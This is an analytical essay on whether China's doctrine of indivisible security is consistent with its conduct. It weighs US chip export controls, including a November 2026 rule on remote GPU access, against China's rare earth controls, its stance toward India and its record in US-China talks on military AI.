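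China's official answer is dialogue based on "respecting and ensuring the security of each and every state", a phrase Fravel quotes from Chinese documents. Governments can start talks on that basis, but it gives them no way to settle the dispute if the talks fail. Fravel also notes that China used the term "indivisible security" in joint statements with Russia in the 2000s and 2010s, so Beijing did not adopt it merely to excuse the invasion of Ukraine.

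China could add that Washington is also the judge in its own case, because no outside body has to approve its finding that a chip endangers American security. Refusing to sell one's own goods differs from vetoing an alliance because it does not restrict what two other countries may agree between themselves. But that difference shrinks when American rules cover goods that one foreign country makes and another wants to buy.

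### A principle without obligations

Romaniuk (2026) points out in *Security Without Institutions* that the GSI has no membership criteria, defence obligations, permanent institutions or means of enforcement. He argues that this leaves China's conduct unconstrained while letting Beijing present arms sales, police training and surveillance technology as contributions to global stability. His evidence comes mainly from South Asia and bears on AI only indirectly. But if a country limited its military AI for the sake of indivisible security, it would have no way under the GSI to check whether China had done the same, whereas OSCE states can at least ask one another to explain their conduct.

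China's foreign ministry says more than 100 countries and international organisations support or appreciate the GSI. Fravel could find no complete list. Of the forty countries he examined in regional organisations that China had courted, seventeen had endorsed the GSI in a joint document with Beijing. He also cites a 2023 survey in Southeast Asia in which 27 percent of respondents were confident that the initiative would benefit the region and 44 percent had little or no confidence. Support may have grown since 2024, but even wide support would not create obligations. A better defence is that international norms often begin as vague declarations. The European states, for example, took seventeen years to get from "indivisibility" to a pledge.

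Mokry (2025) makes a related criticism in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. She compares China's 2025 arms control white paper with its predecessors of 1995 and 2005 and finds that Beijing has expanded its agenda from weapons and troop numbers to outer space, cyberspace, AI and technology controls. In her view, China wants to shape the rules in these fields without accepting "symmetric constraints" on itself, and it will resist any cap on its growing nuclear forces. The comparison clearly shows China's wider ambition, but her conclusion about constraints is partly a forecast and rests more on China's nuclear policy than on its actions on AI.

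Mokry also reports that Guo Xiaobing, an arms control specialist at an institute affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, presents the white paper as a stabilising contribution at a time when treaties are collapsing and the United States is expanding its missile defences. Other Chinese commentators say that China has shown unprecedented openness by giving notice of missile launches and closing old nuclear weapons facilities. Advance notice makes other countries less likely to mistake a test for an attack, but it does not reveal how many warheads China has or plans to build, which is what Western governments want to know.

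### India's objection

China's conduct toward India is critics' main example of a gap between its words and its actions. According to Romaniuk, many in New Delhi think China's talk of indivisible security is inconsistent with its behaviour along the Line of Actual Control, the disputed de facto border between the two countries. They also point to Chinese construction in contested territory and to Beijing's close ties with Pakistan. When Fravel reviewed the positions of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's members, India was the only one that had not endorsed the GSI in a joint statement with China. He suggests India's reluctance may explain why the organisation's 2022 and 2023 summit declarations did not mention the initiative.

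Romaniuk notes that Chinese diplomats often avoid treating the Line of Actual Control as an agreed boundary and refer instead to "the situation on the ground". This lets Beijing present its roads and troops in the disputed areas as an exercise of its sovereignty, and respect for sovereignty is one of the commitments in the Global Security Initiative (GSI). India can say the same about its roads and troops, and the GSI offers no way to choose between the two claims.

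Even if China has broken the principle, that doesn't make the principle wrong. India has responded to Chinese pressure by strengthening the Quad, its partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. Beijing condemns the Quad as bloc politics, so China's efforts to secure its border have helped strengthen the kind of grouping that it says makes it less safe.

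## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls on selling advanced chips to cover renting them out. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could generally rent them legally, for instance by paying a data centre in Malaysia to run its work on them. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that since 2009 BIS had not treated the sale of computing power over a network as an export.

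### The November 2026 rule

Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced chips to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and to any customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than companies use to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days from 19 November,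 when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempted companies with American headquarters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in those countries would divert the chips, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, broke export laws (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

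BIS (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Officials were more direct in the rule itself, writing that it would "undermine the ability" of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson).

China's foreign and commerce ministries replied on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Washington had overstretched national security and called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from what Trump and Xi had agreed and threatened countermeasures if it persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Neither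 reported reply mentions indivisible security, so applying the principle to the rule is an outside interpretation.

On China's reading, the rule is a breach. Officials intended it to weaken Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, and the GSI ties development to security. The rule also covers sales by a Malaysian company to a Chinese buyer, so it goes beyond refusing to supply a rival. The exemption for American companies also helps Beijing's case, because an Indonesian data centre company now needs a licence that its American competitor in Jakarta does not. BIS can punish American companies more easily if they cheat, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

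In the American view, the rule closes a gap, because if selling China a thousand chips would strengthen its armed forces, renting them to China would too. On this view, the United States need not make itself less safe to spare China a loss.

Both readings depend on how much China's armed forces gain from rented chips. If they gain a lot, Washington has good reason to stop the rentals, but doing so makes China less secure. If they gain little, Washington's defensive reason is weak, and China loses business and research more than security. The European pledge concerns only security, so the rule would conflict with it most clearly when Washington needs the rule most.

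### Defence or gain at another's expense

Four days after BIS issued the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may well have been sincere, but a lead that protects American networks would also help Americans attack Chinese ones. This is a security dilemma, in which even sincere precautions frighten the other side.

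If the dilemma is at work, China should respond by trying to protect itself from the controls. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the tighter chip rules of October 2023, described an "intensifying cycle of retribution" and Chinese efforts to replace American technology. When Washington tightened the rules again in December 2024, China quickly restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users (The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024)). By November 2026 Bessent was reporting few Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought these were "probably many years behind". Self-sufficiency was official Chinese industrial policy by 2015, before the controls, but the controls gave Beijing a stronger reason to pursue it, and Washington loses leverage as China makes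 more of its own chips.

Whether the controls count as defensive also depends on whether officials could restrict military computing without restricting civilian computing. Like BIS in 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that military-civil fusion prevents officials from separating the two. There is some evidence that restricted organizations still get access to chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia chips through third parties, and mentions similar reports about China's main nuclear weapons laboratory.

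The technology makes civilian and military uses hard to separate, at least during training. A data centre operator can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but cannot easily tell what the resulting model is for. The finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to a military computer in China. The licence conditions of January 2026, printed in the *Federal Register*, require buyers to screen their customers. Applicants must also list remote users from China and several other countries, but the list does not show what those users are doing.

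Military and civilian uses are easier to separate once a model is in service. An army is unlikely to send secret targeting data to rented servers in Malaysia, whereas a Chinese shopping app might well serve its Thai customers from there. BIS seems to partly accept this, since Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommenders, software that chooses which products or videos people see. Otherwise the threshold depends on how much computing power a customer gets and where it is headquartered. Washington therefore has a good argument for controlling large training runs and a weaker one for limiting everyday commercial services.

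The H200s that Washington has licensed since January could provide a test. If inspectors could follow those chips and found them still in civilian use after several years, BIS would struggle to justify broad limits on rentals as purely defensive. If weapons designers had ended up using many of them, the American case would be much stronger. Washington's response to a reassuring result would be just as informative, because a government interested only in defence would then relax its controls.

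### Does China follow the principle itself?

China's strongest tool is its near-monopoly on processing rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric cars, missiles and fighter aircraft. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it added five more and claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed China's permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would in principle have refused licences for foreign military users and reviewed case by case any licence applications involving AI with potential military uses or advanced chips.

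This was the kind of long-arm jurisdiction that Beijing condemns in American chip rules, and Beijing justified it as Washington does, on grounds of national security. Neither the European pledge nor China's wording makes an exception for retaliation, though a defender could argue that a state under economic attack may use the means it has. The October rules would also have affected companies in Europe, Japan and South Korea that had no part in the dispute. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China's State Council Information Office rejects the use of export controls "as a tool for decoupling" while listing China's own controls as a contribution to non-proliferation.

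Beijing suspended the October rules for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea late that month, but kept the April ones. The problem was still unresolved in May 2026, when the White House said only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages, naming yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium (Financial News, 2026). In September, negotiators discussed extending the 2025 trade arrangement, which included the suspension. After Trump and Xi met again in November, the wider tariff truce still appeared to depend on their next meeting, due in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne.

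China's military AI is harder to judge because little about it is public. In its white paper, China promises not to join an AI arms race, but also says it is developing "military intelligence", meaning AI-enabled forces, in line with "global military revolution trends". These statements are in tension, since most arms races proceed by states trying to keep up with one another. A military AI programme does not by itself breach the principle of indivisible security, which allows states to defend themselves. The double standard is clearer on missile defence. In the white paper, China accuses the United States of pursuing "absolute security" through its planned Golden Dome system, yet describes its own missile defences as "motivated exclusively by self-defense".

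China's decisions on international texts show that it has become less willing to accept limits as the texts have become more detailed. The first three rows below cover summits on responsible military AI, which produced legally nonbinding declarations.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, blueprint for action, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
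| A Coruña, declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly, first resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | Voted in favour |

In The Hague, governments agreed to little more than that military AI should be used responsibly. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China's consistent preference for making rules at the UN does not explain why it abstained there in 2023 on a resolution that mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Its support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons is weak evidence that it would accept limits on military AI, because in 2018 Chinese diplomats defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, and few armies would want such a weapon. By 2026 the United States had also stepped back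 from the summit process, so China was no longer unusual among the great powers.

China has, however, accepted intrusive inspection of civilian industry where other countries accept it too. According to the white paper, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had visited China 701 times by the end of 2024, including 508 visits to civilian industrial plants. China also supports a binding agreement to verify the ban on biological weapons. On nuclear weapons, by contrast, it argues that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most, and it offers no inspections in its papers on military AI.

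The best evidence of sincerity would be a limit that required China to give something up. If China offered to open its military AI to inspection on the same terms as its chemical plants, or dropped its claim over foreign-made goods while American chip controls remained, critics would have to revise their view. If China keeps reviving the October rules whenever talks go badly, it will be hard to distinguish its practice from Washington's.

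### A help to arms control or a price for it

In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. The two governments had restarted those talks only the previous November. China's foreign ministry said Washington would have to respect China's "core interests" before they could continue. Beijing did set a condition here, though it concerned Taiwan rather than chips. The reasoning resembles indivisible security, since China declined to discuss limits on its forces while the United States was, in its view, making it less safe.

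Four months later, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China agreed to this even though the United States was still arming Taiwan and restricting chip exports. Washington tightened the chip controls again about two weeks later, and China retaliated by restricting mineral exports but did not renounce the statement. Two months before Lima, Beijing had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained a similar nuclear clause. It may have preferred to settle the matter directly with Washington.

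The Lima statement required very little of either government. Neither had announced a plan to let software launch nuclear weapons, and neither agreed to inspections. They did not need a shared doctrine to reach it, since fear of an accidental nuclear war was reason enough. The statement shows that China's objections to chip controls do not prevent all agreement on military AI, but not whether China would accept a limit on something it wanted to build.

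The talks of 2026 followed a similar course. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed on a regular dialogue, with another round due in November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The White House did not define an incident (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

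The November rule, which came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, then tested whether China would make these contacts depend on chips. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but in its reported statement it did not threaten the AI talks, and the meeting went ahead. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The disputes over chips and export controls remained (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

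Bessent's account leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. The broader version would require a person to take part each time a weapon selected a target, while the narrower one would let a commander approve an operation at the start and leave the rest to machines.

Chinese officials have brought chips into discussions of AI. They protested against American restrictions in Geneva in May 2024, at the first official talks between the two governments on AI, but they did attend. Beijing also criticises technology barriers in the white paper, the two earlier foreign ministry papers on military AI and the ministries' reported replies to the November rule, but it does not demand in any of them that Washington lift chip controls before talks can begin or limits can be agreed.

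Beijing may still want concessions in return for cooperation. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* assesses that Xi promoted "strategic stability" in May partly to forestall new tariffs and export controls, and to encourage American pressure on Taiwan. Holding the first AI dialogue within trade consultations made it easier to exchange concessions for cooperation. Washington also bargains over controls. In 2025 it suspended an extension of its export blacklist as part of the deal in which China suspended its October rules. ABC News reported that Trump has suggested Lutnick may have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

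Washington also limits what the talks can achieve. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which rules out the UN institution that Beijing proposes. Even if China dropped every complaint about chips, the two governments would still disagree about who should make the rules.

Only a proposal that would require both countries to give something up can test the charge that China's doctrine makes arms control conditional on an end to US chip controls. Suppose Washington offered equal, inspected limits on AI that selects targets but kept its chip controls. If Beijing accepted, the charge would fail. If Beijing found the limits fair but refused to sign until Washington lifted the controls, the charge would be proved. A refusal to admit inspectors on any terms would point to a different obstacle, China's preference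 for secrecy about its forces.
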